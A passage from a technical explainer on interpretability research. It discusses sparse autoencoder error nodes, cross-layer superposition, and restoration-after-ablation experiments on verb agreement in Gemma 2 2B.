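*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways to distribute a fixed budget of 360 active latents per token. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training CLTs. By these figures, between a fifth and two fifths of the influence in CLT graphs comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

The two scores in a table row can differ a lot because a path has to avoid errors at every step. If each step has an 80% chance of leading back to something other than an error, a path of 2.3 steps avoids errors about 60% of the time. At 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. These path lengths are the averages that Ameisen and colleagues report for the two kinds of dictionary on another prompt, and the resulting percentages are close to the replacement scores in the table. Much of the CLT's advantage therefore probably comes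 from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step. The drawback of shorter paths is that a CLT can skip steps that the original model takes.

Scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other. The open CLTs in *CLT-Forge* explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, less than Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model, but have higher replacement scores. The models and prompts differ, and either difference could be the reason. Studies also differ in which nodes they count as explained. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph for display, they count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. In the tool Neuronpedia's scores, as defined in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only latents that a researcher has placed in labelled groups count as explained.

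Absolute values can also make errors look more important than they are. If latents contribute 5 to a node and two error nodes contribute 2 and −2, the errors get 44% of the influence even though they cancel. Averages hide the worst cases. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace where they came from.

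A low error share also doesn't mean that researchers understand the rest of the graph. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built graphs from the MLPs' own neurons, keeping only the most active ones. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than these neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Keeping all the neurons gives a perfect score of 1, because nothing is missing, but the graph is no easier to understand than the original MLPs. They also found that transcoder latents without a close match to a single neuron vary more between training runs. Some of the influence that counts as explained may therefore depend on the particular dictionary.

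### What a high score establishes

In the method of Marks and colleagues, an error node gets a high score only if its error differs between the two prompts and the difference lies along a direction that affects the answer. A high score therefore means the error is not just a constant offset or variation that has no effect on later layers. Influence in an attribution graph is weaker evidence because it compares the error with zero rather than with its value on another prompt, so an error vector that was the same on every prompt could still have a large influence.

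Neither measure shows what the error contains, because shrinkage can produce the same score as a missing feature. If a latent has the right direction but its values are 10% too low, the error node gets a tenth of the feature's score. A missing feature with a tenth of the effect would give the error node the same score.

An error node's high score doesn't show where the content of the error arose. Suppose one layer writes a feature to the residual stream and the SAEs at the next ten layers all fail to reconstruct it. The circuit will then contain ten high-scoring error nodes, and adding up their scores would count the same feature ten times. Removing the errors and restoring particular latents in later layers is more informative, because it tests whether the errors affected the answer through those latents.

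## Features computed jointly by several layers

An error node can also score highly because the model has not finished computing a feature at that layer. Earlier layers may have written part of the feature to the residual stream, too weakly for the SAE to represent, with later layers adding the rest. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, the preliminary project report that includes Hua's probing experiments, suggests that SAE errors may contain such intermediate features. This suggestion is based on the hypothesis of cross-layer superposition, which holds that neurons in several layers compute a feature jointly and roughly in parallel.

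### Two layers as parallel branches

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, set out the hypothesis in a preliminary note published by Anthropic in October 2024. Their starting point is that the residual stream is a sum. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the stream after two MLPs is

$$h_2 = h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0)\big)$$

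Suppose the second MLP's input weights ignore the directions in which the first MLP writes. Then the second MLP gives the same output as if the first did not exist:

$$h_2 = h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0) + \mathrm{MLP}_2(h_0)$$

If a later MLP does not use an earlier MLP's output, a single wider MLP containing both sets of neurons would produce the same combined output. In a trained model, the later MLP usually uses some of the earlier one's output, so Lindsey and colleagues call the layers "almost parallel branches".

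Computing a feature jointly lets a model divide one step of a computation between layers. Lindsey and colleagues think models might naturally do this when they have more layers than the computation has steps. For example, a 20-layer model that needs only three steps for a task could use neurons from several layers for each step.

Superposition among neurons means that each neuron helps to compute many features. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that jointly compute these features are in different layers. Superposition in the residual stream is about storing features rather than computing them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes it as compression, because the model has already computed the features and only has to fit them into fewer dimensions.

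### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

The clearest constructed example builds on a result about pairwise ANDs in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). A network receives $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, with only a few on at once, and must compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$ for inputs $b_1$ and $b_2$.

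Hänni and colleagues share the neurons between pairs instead. They connect each neuron to each input with probability $p$ and give it a bias of −1, so neuron $i$ has the value

$$n_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_i} b_k - 1\Big)$$

where $S_i$ is the random set of inputs it is connected to. The neuron is active only if at least two of those inputs are on. The AND of inputs A and B is then the average value of all neurons connected to both.

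With 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.1$, about 100 neurons are connected to both A and B. About 10 of these are also connected to a third input, C, and about one to both C and a fourth input, D.

| Inputs that are on | Values of the 100 neurons | Readout of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All have value 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 90 have value 1, 10 have value 2 | 1.1 |
| A and C | 10 have value 1 | 0.1 |
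| C and D | One has value 1 | 0.01 |
| A only | All have value 0 | 0 |

The readout is slightly wrong whenever other inputs are on, but the errors stay small if few inputs are on at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error tolerance, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of $m$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem requires a width of about the square root of $m$, up to logarithmic factors. (Their abstract gives the weaker figure of $m^{2/3}$.)

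### Scattering the neurons over many layers

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, turned this into an example of cross-layer superposition by moving the neurons into different layers of a residual network:

1. Divide the residual stream into two subspaces at right angles, one for the inputs and one for the outputs.
2. Assign each neuron of the original construction to a random MLP layer.
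3. Let every neuron read only from the input subspace and write only to the output subspace.

No neuron writes to the input subspace, so the inputs are the same at every layer, and a neuron has the same value wherever it is. No neuron reads the output subspace, so a partial result can't disturb the rest of the computation. If neuron $i$ is in layer $\ell(i)$ and writes in direction $r_i$, the output subspace after layer $\ell$ contains

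$$o_\ell = \sum_{i:\ \ell(i) \le \ell} n_i\, r_i$$

After the last layer, the sum includes every neuron, and the network has computed all the ANDs as if its neurons were in one wide MLP. No single layer contains the AND of A and B, so a researcher reading it directly from the neurons would need to combine neurons from all the layers.

Suppose the network has 10 MLP layers, so each contains about 10 of the 100 neurons for A and B. When both inputs are on, the readout rises by about 0.1 per layer, reaching 0.5 after the fifth. Its value after the first layer, 0.1, is the same as the final value when A and C are on and B is off.

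In this construction, a half-computed feature is noisier as well as weaker. A probe trained on an early layer could correct for the lower strength by scaling up its readout, but it would have fewer neurons to average over, so interference would vary more between pairs. One extra active input adds 0.1 on average with either 10 or 100 neurons, but the standard deviation is about 0.09 with 10 and 0.03 with 100.

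Learning the feature also lowers the loss less for an SAE trained on a middle layer. In Dorrell's formula for an ideal SAE, a latent lowers the loss in proportion to $(a-\lambda)^2$, where $a$ is the feature's strength and $\lambda$ sets the sparsity penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent for a feature that has strength 4 at the last layer and 2 at the middle layer lowers the loss nine times as much at the last layer. If the feature's strength at the middle layer were 1, a latent there would not lower the loss at all. An SAE at the last layer might therefore have a latent for the AND while an SAE at the middle layer leaves it in the error.

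### Whether training finds such solutions

The construction shows that a network could work this way, and some small trained networks do spread functions over layers. To test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights rather than its activations into parts, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network with 100 input features, a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that this network computes individual functions with neurons from both layers. The same paper also studied a version with 102 input features and 51 neurons over three MLPs.

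Later work on a one-layer version raises doubts about why such networks share neurons. The task is to compute the ReLU of each input, and the naive solution handles half of the inputs and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) explains that the original one-layer network beat this solution because of an effect tied to its residual connection, not superposition. Without that connection, training on squared error led to the naive solution.

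Computation in superposition probably did appear when the loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, if the naive solution has an error of 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, a solution with an error of 0.71 on every input has the same average squared error (about 0.5) but half the average fourth power (0.25 instead of 0.5). The trained examples therefore show that one function can involve neurons in two layers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces networks that use this to compute more functions than they have neurons.

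Training may also produce different circuits from the ones in the proof. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a small network trained on the pairwise-AND problem. Shi and colleagues found no published guarantee that gradient training reaches the hand-built constructions.

### What an unfinished feature leaves in the error

In this invented example, four successive layers each add 1 unit to a feature's strength, always in the same direction. An SAE after each layer has a latent for that direction. The latent outputs the feature's exact strength if it is above 2.5, and zero otherwise.

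| After layer | Strength of the feature | Value of the latent | Left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The error contains the feature after layers 1 and 2, and the latent represents it in later layers. A circuit study would find two important error nodes followed by two important latents, and deleting the early errors would lower the feature's final strength. This fits the idea that the error contains unfinished features.

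But every number in the table would be the same if layer 1 formed the feature alone and each later layer detected it and added another unit. Layers 2 to 4 would then be responding to what layer 1 wrote, whereas in the joint case they compute their contributions from the feature's inputs and would make them even if layer 1 had added nothing. Recording strengths, latents and errors in an undisturbed run can't distinguish the two cases, so finding a feature in early errors and then in later latents doesn't favor joint computation over this alternative.

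The pattern also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the error would be zero after every layer, whether or not the four layers had computed the feature jointly.

An unfinished feature doesn't have to be in the nonlinear error either. After layer 2, its strength never reaches 2.5, so the error always contains the whole feature, and most of it may count as linear error. Measuring nonlinear error is therefore not a way to find unfinished features.

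### Joint computation, persistence, amplification and drift

A feature can appear at more than one layer for several reasons. *fmxcoders*, a paper on dictionaries that cover several layers, lists features that emerge in stages, persist in the residual stream, or are computed jointly by parallel MLPs. Separating four cases helps in interpreting SAE errors.

| Process | What the layers do | Strength after layers 1 to 4 |
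|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | Each layer computes a part of the feature from its inputs | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Amplification | Layer 1 forms the feature, and later layers read it and strengthen it | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Persistence | Layer 1 forms the feature, and later layers leave it alone | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Drift | Layer 1 forms the feature, and later layers turn it in another direction | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

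Features in a residual stream persist across layers by default, so per-layer dictionaries repeat many of them. Lindsey and colleagues give a five-layer example in which two features are present throughout. The MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a third feature, which is still present in the fifth. Separate SAEs need 13 latents to describe this, 10 of them repeats. All three features appear at several layers, but only the third is computed jointly.

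Drift occurs only when a later layer actively changes the feature. Suppose a feature is at (4, 0) in some plane and a layer adds (0, 3). The result, (4, 3), has length 5 and points 37 degrees away from the original direction, so one addition both amplifies and turns the feature. Joint computation can also look like drift. If one layer contributes (1, 0) and the next contributes (0, 1), the direction turns by 45 degrees while the feature grows.

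In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even where the features stayed strong. They conclude that residual connections don't simply pass these features along. MLPs seem to relay many features along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly. This is evidence against pure persistence, but it doesn't favour joint computation over relaying. The gradual growth they also observed is, as they say, equally consistent with amplification.

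A representation can improve gradually across layers without the layers working in parallel. When a language model had to recall an athlete's sport, MLPs 2 to 6 gradually improved the representation of the sport, but they did so by building on one another. Cutting the connections between these layers damaged the recall, whereas cutting such connections in the scattered AND network would change nothing.

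Not everyone uses the term "cross-layer superposition" for joint computation. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses it to mean that a few features active at several layers at once together encode one concept. A feature that one layer computes and another copies in a new direction could fit that definition. The paper's single SAE, trained on the residual stream of all layers, had latents that were active at different layers for different prompts. Each latent has the same direction at every layer, so a feature whose direction changes enough between layers would appear as a series of latents.

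### Does a model need several layers for its features?

A single layer may also lack the capacity to represent all of a model's features, which is a separate reason to look beyond single layers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that a dictionary of 13 million features had ones for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimates that Claude has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary, most of them very rare.

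Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, turns the question of capacity into a puzzle. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a transformer's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. The number of parameters is roughly the square of the width times the number of layers, so doubling the width and keeping a quarter of the layers leaves it unchanged. Katta counts one neuron per dimension of a layer. With illustrative sizes and a million features, the comparison looks like this:

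| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 48 | 12 |
| Parameters | 50 million | 50 million |
| Neurons in total | 49,152 | 24,576 |
| Features per neuron | 20 | 41 |

If both models reach the same loss on the same data, Katta assumes that they learn the same features. Model B then has to store twice as many per neuron. A result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits this. If each feature is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the number of features per neuron can be at most about

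$$\frac{1}{q \ln(1/q)}$$

up to a constant. Taking that constant as 1, the limit is 22 for features active on 1% of inputs, so model A fits and model B doesn't. Model B would need features active on only about 0.4% of inputs. But how often a feature is active depends on the data, which are the same for both. Katta concludes that either the two models don't learn the same features or superposition within single layers is not the whole story.

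The contradiction arises only if models are close to the limit on features per neuron, and Katta gives no evidence that they are. If model A could hold 200 features per neuron and uses 20, model B can use 41. The count also assigns each feature to a single layer. If every feature persisted through all the layers, each layer would hold the full million, and model B would be less crowded than model A, with 488 features per neuron instead of 977.

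Katta considers cross-layer superposition as a solution, but notes that the number of features would have to grow faster than linearly with the number of neurons. This can't mean the total number of neurons, because faster growth would only increase model B's disadvantage. With quadratic growth, half the neurons would hold a quarter of the features. The puzzle would be resolved if capacity grew with the square of the width and in proportion to the number of layers, as the number of parameters does.

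Computation within single layers may already have such a capacity. *Circuits in Superposition 2* studies how many small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, can share a network with $D$ neurons per layer if at most $z$ of them are active at once. Up to logarithmic factors, the maximum is

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

For $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $z = 3$ this is about 111,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons. Doubling the width quadruples the number of circuits, which makes up for having a quarter of the layers. Models A and B could therefore carry out the same total number of steps without spreading any single step over several layers.

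In the same analysis, storage capacity is far higher, growing exponentially with $D$ for a fixed number of active circuits. Computation is more limited because active circuits produce small spurious signals in inactive ones, and these signals enter the next layer as noise. The scattered AND network avoids this by writing its outputs to a subspace that none of its neurons read. A real model that reads a partial result early would also pick up the noise in it.

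*Circuits in Superposition 2* does not give a capacity for the cross-layer case, because its networks have no residual stream and each layer of a small circuit is confined to one layer of the large network. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues report finding no published capacity bound for features distributed across layers, and they warn that adding up the widths of the layers would not provide one. In model A the widths sum to 49,152, but successive states of the residual stream largely repeat one another, and a later layer can read only the 1,024 numbers that reach it. A researcher who records every layer has access to more than the model does at any one point, so a bound would have to specify whether it covers what the researcher can record or what the model can read.

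## Removing the errors and restoring chosen features

If an SAE's errors contain features that several layers are still building, deleting the errors should keep later latents from reaching their usual values. Setting those latents back to their usual values should then undo the harm to the model's performance. Kutsyk, Tim Hua, Alice Rigg and Andre Assis tested this on one grammatical task in Gemma 2 2B during AI Safety Camp, which ran from January to April 2025. Their published results are preliminary. They offer cross-layer superposition as one possible explanation, though not all of them fully accept it.

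### Prompts that distort the faithfulness score

The task is verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The girl that the assistants hate", the model should prefer "goes" to "go", even though a plural noun is closer to the verb. The answer metric is the log probability of the correct form minus the log probability of the wrong one. The team used the Gemma Scope SAEs and scored nodes with attribution patching. For residual-stream error nodes, these scores correlated almost perfectly with the effects of actually patching the nodes, but they missed some differences between layers.

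The team first repeated the faithfulness measurements of Marks and colleagues. Removing the residual-stream errors again hurt the model far more than removing the attention and MLP errors, so they studied only the residual stream in later experiments.

Many individual prompts had faithfulness scores far outside the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the averages. Most of these were prompts where the model had little preference for either verb form and the metric lay between −1 and 1. The metric also lies in this range when every node is mean-ablated, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula can be close to zero. Suppose the full model scores 0.6 on a prompt, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 1.5. The faithfulness is then (1.5 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 10. If 19 other prompts each have a faithfulness of 0.5, this one prompt raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.975.

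The team therefore kept only prompts on which the full model's metric exceeded 4, where the correct form was at least 55 times as probable as the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts. Mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526 for a circuit with about 1,000 nodes, and by around 0.3 for other circuit sizes. The team makes no claim about the curves that Marks and colleagues published, partly because those used integrated gradients to select nodes.

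The 1,000-node circuit worked well on about half of the filtered prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. A mean near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the circuit was partly successful on a typical prompt. The restoration results below are also means, so a partial recovery could be a full recovery on some prompts and none on others. These results also apply only to the third of prompts on which the model is most confident. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator would have limited the effect of the outliers without discarding any prompts.

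### The error at layer 17

The idea for the experiment came from the circuit diagram that Marks and colleagues published for this task. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. In the diagram, attention moves the subject's grammatical number to the last word of the clause ("hate" in the example) at layer 16. Before layer 16, the error nodes at this word mostly influence other error nodes.

The error node with the highest score is at layer 17. It feeds directly into a layer 18 latent labelled "plural subject", the most important latent in the circuit up to that point. After layer 18, the error nodes have much lower scores and stop influencing latents. The team suggested that the errors matter only as intermediate steps in computing the important latents, and that the model uses those latents instead once it has formed them.

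The diagram also has a strong edge from the most important latent at layer 19 to the error at layer 20, although that error has a very low score and influences nothing later. The team thought later errors might be leftovers of the latents. A node can have a strong incoming edge and a low score because its score is approximately the sum of its incoming edge scores. For example, an edge of 2 from one latent and edges totalling −1.9 from other nodes give a score of 0.1.

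### How much the restored latents recovered

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model normally on a prompt and record the values of the latents.
2. Run it again, replacing the residual-stream error at the last word with its dataset average in layers 0 to 23.
3. In each of the chosen layers, set the latents with the highest attribution scores back to their recorded values.
4. Measure the faithfulness of the resulting answer.

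The team left the errors at layers 24 and 25 in place. The features should be complete by those layers, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to these errors.

| Latents restored | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| "Plural subject" at layer 18 | No gain |
| 25 at layer 18 | Up to about 0.6 |
| 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

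Restoring the one latent did nothing, so the narrow version of the hypothesis is false. But restoring 25 latents at layer 18 recovered about half of what the ablation had removed, and adding layer 19 raised this to between 70 and 85%. Full recovery took as few as 18 latents spread over six layers.

Leaving out layers 16 and 17 changed little. In a stricter version, the team also ablated the errors at the word "that", where nearly all the other high-scoring error nodes are, and restored attention and MLP latents as well as residual-stream ones. The results were again very similar. The team regarded layer 21 as a checkpoint because restoring latents there was enough for full recovery, though it wasn't necessary if enough latents at layers 19 and 20 had their usual values.

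They therefore revised the hypothesis to propose that more than one feature is in cross-layer superposition, some of them at layer 19, and that this explains most, but not all, of what the error nodes do in this circuit.

### Changing how many errors to ablate

The team checked their choice to leave the last two errors in place by varying the last layer at which they ablated errors, always restoring 25 latents per layer. Performance was best when they ablated errors up to layer 23, as in the main experiment. Restoring latents beyond layer 21 brought almost no further gain.

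Ablating fewer errors often lowered faithfulness, although it should have helped. Faithfulness fell as the team left more of the late errors intact, and was lowest when the ablation stopped at layer 18 or 19. This is likely because the model computes an intact error from a state that the earlier ablations have damaged. The error can carry this damage past the restored latents, while replacing the error with an average prevents this.

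Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 helped substantially only if the ablation stopped at layer 16 or 17. Ablating the layer 18 error as well cancelled the benefit. So some of the information that later layers depend on probably still passes through the layer 18 error, which has the second-highest score of all the error nodes.

The last two errors behaved differently from the rest. Ablating the layer 24 error lowered faithfulness considerably if the restored latents came from layers up to 20, but not if they included layer 21. This error is also the only one with a negative score, meaning that replacing it with its value from the contrasting prompt moves the answer away from the verb form that fits that prompt. No choice of restored layers made up for ablating the layer 25 error.

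The full recovery in the table depends on keeping the layer 25 error. In a separate test, ablating the errors at layers 22 to 25 in an otherwise intact model had very little effect, so the layer 25 error becomes important only after the earlier ablations. Its position just before the final readout therefore doesn't fully explain why it is needed. The earlier ablations may put the model in an unusual state that the layer 25 SAE reconstructs badly, which would leave more of the answer in the error.

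### Which layers' errors matter most

In this separate test, the team ablated the errors in a sliding window of four neighbouring layers and restored nothing. Layers 14 to 17 mattered most. Performance dropped noticeably when layer 14 entered the window and improved when layer 17 left it. Windows starting before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, and those starting at layer 18 or later had little effect.

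The team also ablated the errors in a growing range of layers, starting from the first layer in one test and from the last in another. The damage increased gradually, with a larger jump at layer 18. Together these tests suggest that layers 11 to 18 are critical. Ablating the errors in just those eight layers reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

This range begins too early for the simplest form of the hypothesis. According to the circuit diagram, the subject's number reaches the last word only at layer 16, so errors at layers 11 to 15 shouldn't yet contain a partly built "plural subject" feature. Some information about number may arrive earlier, in a form that the SAEs miss. Or the early errors may hold something else that the task requires, such as an end-of-clause marker that attention uses to find the subject. Such a marker would be the same for singular and plural subjects, so it would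 get a low attribution score, but ablation could still hurt performance if the marker's strength varies between prompts. The marker would be an ordinary feature that the SAEs missed, and several layers wouldn't need to compute it jointly.

To test whether errors behave like latents, the team ablated errors in four-layer windows and compared the effect with that of ablating latents. In each layer, they ablated the top latent, the top ten, or a group whose attribution score slightly exceeded the error's. In early and middle layers, faithfulness stayed above 0.7 in all cases, but ablating errors did somewhat more damage than ablating the matched latents. In late layers, ablating latents destroyed performance, as expected from their much higher attribution scores.

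In eight-layer windows, ablating errors did far more damage than ablating the top ten latents per layer, even where those latents had the higher total score. This suggests that errors differ from latents, but the total score is a poor basis for the comparison because it adds up the effects of changing one node at a time, whereas losses at successive layers can compound.

The team thought the evidence was too noisy for a firm conclusion, and noted that a proper comparison would need errors made up of known latents. A researcher could create such errors by removing some known latents from the dictionaries of successive layers, so that the removed latents' contributions become part of the error.

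### Why recovery does not reveal what the errors held

Restoring a late latent gives the model the value it failed to compute, whatever caused the failure. Suppose a latent at layer 21 normally has the value 4, and ablating the earlier errors reduces it to 1. The errors may have contained a partly computed version of that feature, a separate feature that the model needs to compute it, or just corrections for distortions that the SAEs introduced. Setting the latent back to 4 improves the answer by the same amount in each case.

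Restoring enough latents almost guarantees some recovery. Restoring every latent at layer 21 would replace the damaged activation with the SAE's reconstruction of the normal one, plus an average error. This would remove all earlier damage at that word, so faithfulness would depend only on how well the SAE reconstructs layer 21 and on the ablations in later layers.

The small number of latents needed is the informative part of the result. Even that is not very surprising for late layers, because Marks and colleagues found that removing only a few latents from the same kind of circuit eliminated the model's performance. If a few latents carry most of the answer, restoring them should recover most of it.

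The recovery may also be overstated. Suppose that in the normal run some latents add 9 to the metric and others subtract 4, which gives 5. With the errors ablated, they add 2 and subtract 1, which gives 1. If the experimenter restores only supporting latents, the metric returns to 5 once they add 6, because the opposing latents still subtract only 1. This would count as full recovery, although a third of the original support is missing. The risk is greatest if the ranking favours latents that support the correct answer.

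The errors could affect the answer through the late latents, or through a separate path that runs from error to error and bypasses those latents. Restoring late latents made the answer as good as before while the errors at layers 18 to 23 remained ablated, so the model doesn't appear to need a separate path through those errors. Ablating late errors on their own had only a weak effect, which the team treats as modest evidence against this path.

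A control would show whether these results are specific to SAE errors. An experimenter could leave the errors intact, damage the same layers with random displacements that lower faithfulness to 0.13, and restore the same latents. If the answer recovers just as well, the recovery is evidence about the late latents, not about the errors.

### Missed and redundant features

The team thinks the most obvious alternative explanation is that the errors contain complete features the SAEs failed to learn. Some of these features would affect the answer through the restored latents and others through different paths, which could explain why restoring layers 18 and 19 wasn't quite enough.

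They find this explanation unsatisfying because the early error nodes connect so strongly to one another. If the connections come from one feature passing through unchanged, about 12 SAEs in a row must have failed to learn it. Verb agreement is very common in English, so its features shouldn't be hard to learn.

If one SAE misses a feature that stays weak for 12 layers, the others probably will too, which weakens this objection. The SAEs have the same design and the same kind of training data, and the residual stream changes little between neighbouring layers, so detecting the feature is almost the same problem for each SAE. If they failed independently and each had a 50% chance of missing the feature, all 12 would miss it once in 4,096 cases. The team also acknowledges that errors composed of many features could have strong edges between them even if only one of those features affects the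 next error.

It is not unusual for SAEs to miss even common features. In the simplest synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In a more realistic test, JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope, explained 71% of the variance and found less than a tenth of the features. A TopK SAE found nearly all the features in the simple test and 43% in the realistic one, so the result depends on the SAE's design. The SAEs in the realistic test recovered only the most strongly active features. Grammatical number is common, but an early trace of it could still be too weak for an SAE to learn.

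The team prefers a variant of this explanation, in which the errors contain older, redundant features. Training may produce several mechanisms for the same task, and a less important one could survive alongside the main one if it does no harm. This would explain why SAEs at many layers represent the main features but omit the older ones. However, ablating the errors at layers 11 to 18 removes about 70% of the model's performance. This is evidence against the explanation, because a model with an intact main mechanism should still perform well without a redundant one. If the answer depends on the older features, they aren't redundant, and this explanation becomes the same as the missed-features one.

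### Unfamiliar inputs and the two kinds of error

Later layers may also fail because a reconstruction with an average error is unlike anything they received in training. The error would then be useful for keeping the activation within the normal range, even if it contains no feature.

A reader named Clément raised this possibility in a comment on the published results. He suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error that Engels and colleagues had separated. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the explanation would be "pretty boring", because that part may just prevent the reconstruction from being out of distribution. If the linear part mattered, the errors might contain intermediate representations that are weak and spread over several dimensions. An SAE would gain little from learning these, because it would need several latents for a small improvement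 in reconstruction.

For example, a vector of length 3 spread evenly over nine perpendicular directions has a length of only 1 along each. Under a sparsity penalty with λ = 1 in Dorrell's formula, a latent for any one of these directions doesn't lower the loss. A single latent pointing along the whole vector would lower it, but only on inputs with about the same combination of directions.

Kutsyk replied that a failure caused by unfamiliar inputs was plausible, but that it didn't explain why patching the errors alone has an effect. When the team gave an error node its value from a prompt with the other subject number, the model became more likely to choose the other verb form. This suggests that the error contains information about the prompt. Clément agreed that this made his explanation much weaker, though both explanations could be partly right.

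The patching result rules out an error that is the same on every prompt and only keeps the activation in its usual range, but it leaves open distortion by the SAE, because shrinkage also varies with the prompt. If the latent for a plural feature is always too low, the error contains a little of that feature on plural prompts and none on singular ones, so patching the error pushes the answer towards the other verb form.

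Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts wouldn't settle this either, because proportional shrinkage is entirely linear and features in superposition can leave nonlinear error. The split would still be worth making on this task. Engels and colleagues found that, on general text, the nonlinear error contributes to the loss increase in proportion to its size, so if only one part mattered here, that would show verb agreement is a special case.

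### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model reacts to it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when components were ablated while a language model recalled facts, later components partly made up for the loss, a behaviour called self-repair. The total effect of an ablation may therefore not reflect what the component does in the intact model.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this from factual recall to ordinary training text. For each attention head, the study took the 2% of tokens on which the head had the greatest direct effect and replaced the head's output with its output from another input. Later layers compensated imperfectly in several models, by amounts that varied from head to head. Part of the compensation came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written.

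In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components, which they call counterweights, oppose the signal all the time rather than switching on in response to damage, and that this opposition weakens when the signal does. Suppose an error adds 2 to the answer metric and a later counterweight normally subtracts 40% of whatever the error adds. Ablating the error then lowers the metric by only 1.2, because the counterweight's subtraction of 0.8 disappears as well.

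To test this, they used pairs of true and false statements and varied the strength of a signal instead of simply deleting it. In each of four models, they first identified one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They set these neurons to values along a scale where λ = 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. If $a$ is the neuron's normal value and $a'$ its value on the other statement, setting it to $v$ corresponds to

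$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on only after damage would have given a bent line, but straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

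This is good evidence for a constant opposing influence on that task. The proportion of counterweights may not apply elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Their other test case, a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, gave a similar result. Seven of its ten attention heads followed a line, and all seven acted as counterweights.

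Ablating late errors has little effect, but self-repair makes this weaker evidence that they are unimportant, because later layers may compensate for part of the loss. The layer 24 error's negative score is also consistent with it acting as a counterweight, since it opposes the number signal in the normal run. However, self-repair can't explain the main result, because it makes ablations look less harmful, and ablating the errors in this study still reduced faithfulness to 0.13.

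### The zero-ablation puzzle

When the team repeated the restoration experiment with zero ablation, they expected worse results. Setting the error to zero leaves only the SAE's reconstruction, which is further from the original activation on average than the reconstruction plus the mean error. For an error $e$ with mean $\bar e$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e-\bar e\rVert^2 + \lVert\bar e\rVert^2$$

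so zero ablation adds the squared length of the mean error to the average squared distance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the general assumption that moving activations away from plausible values harms performance much more often than it helps.

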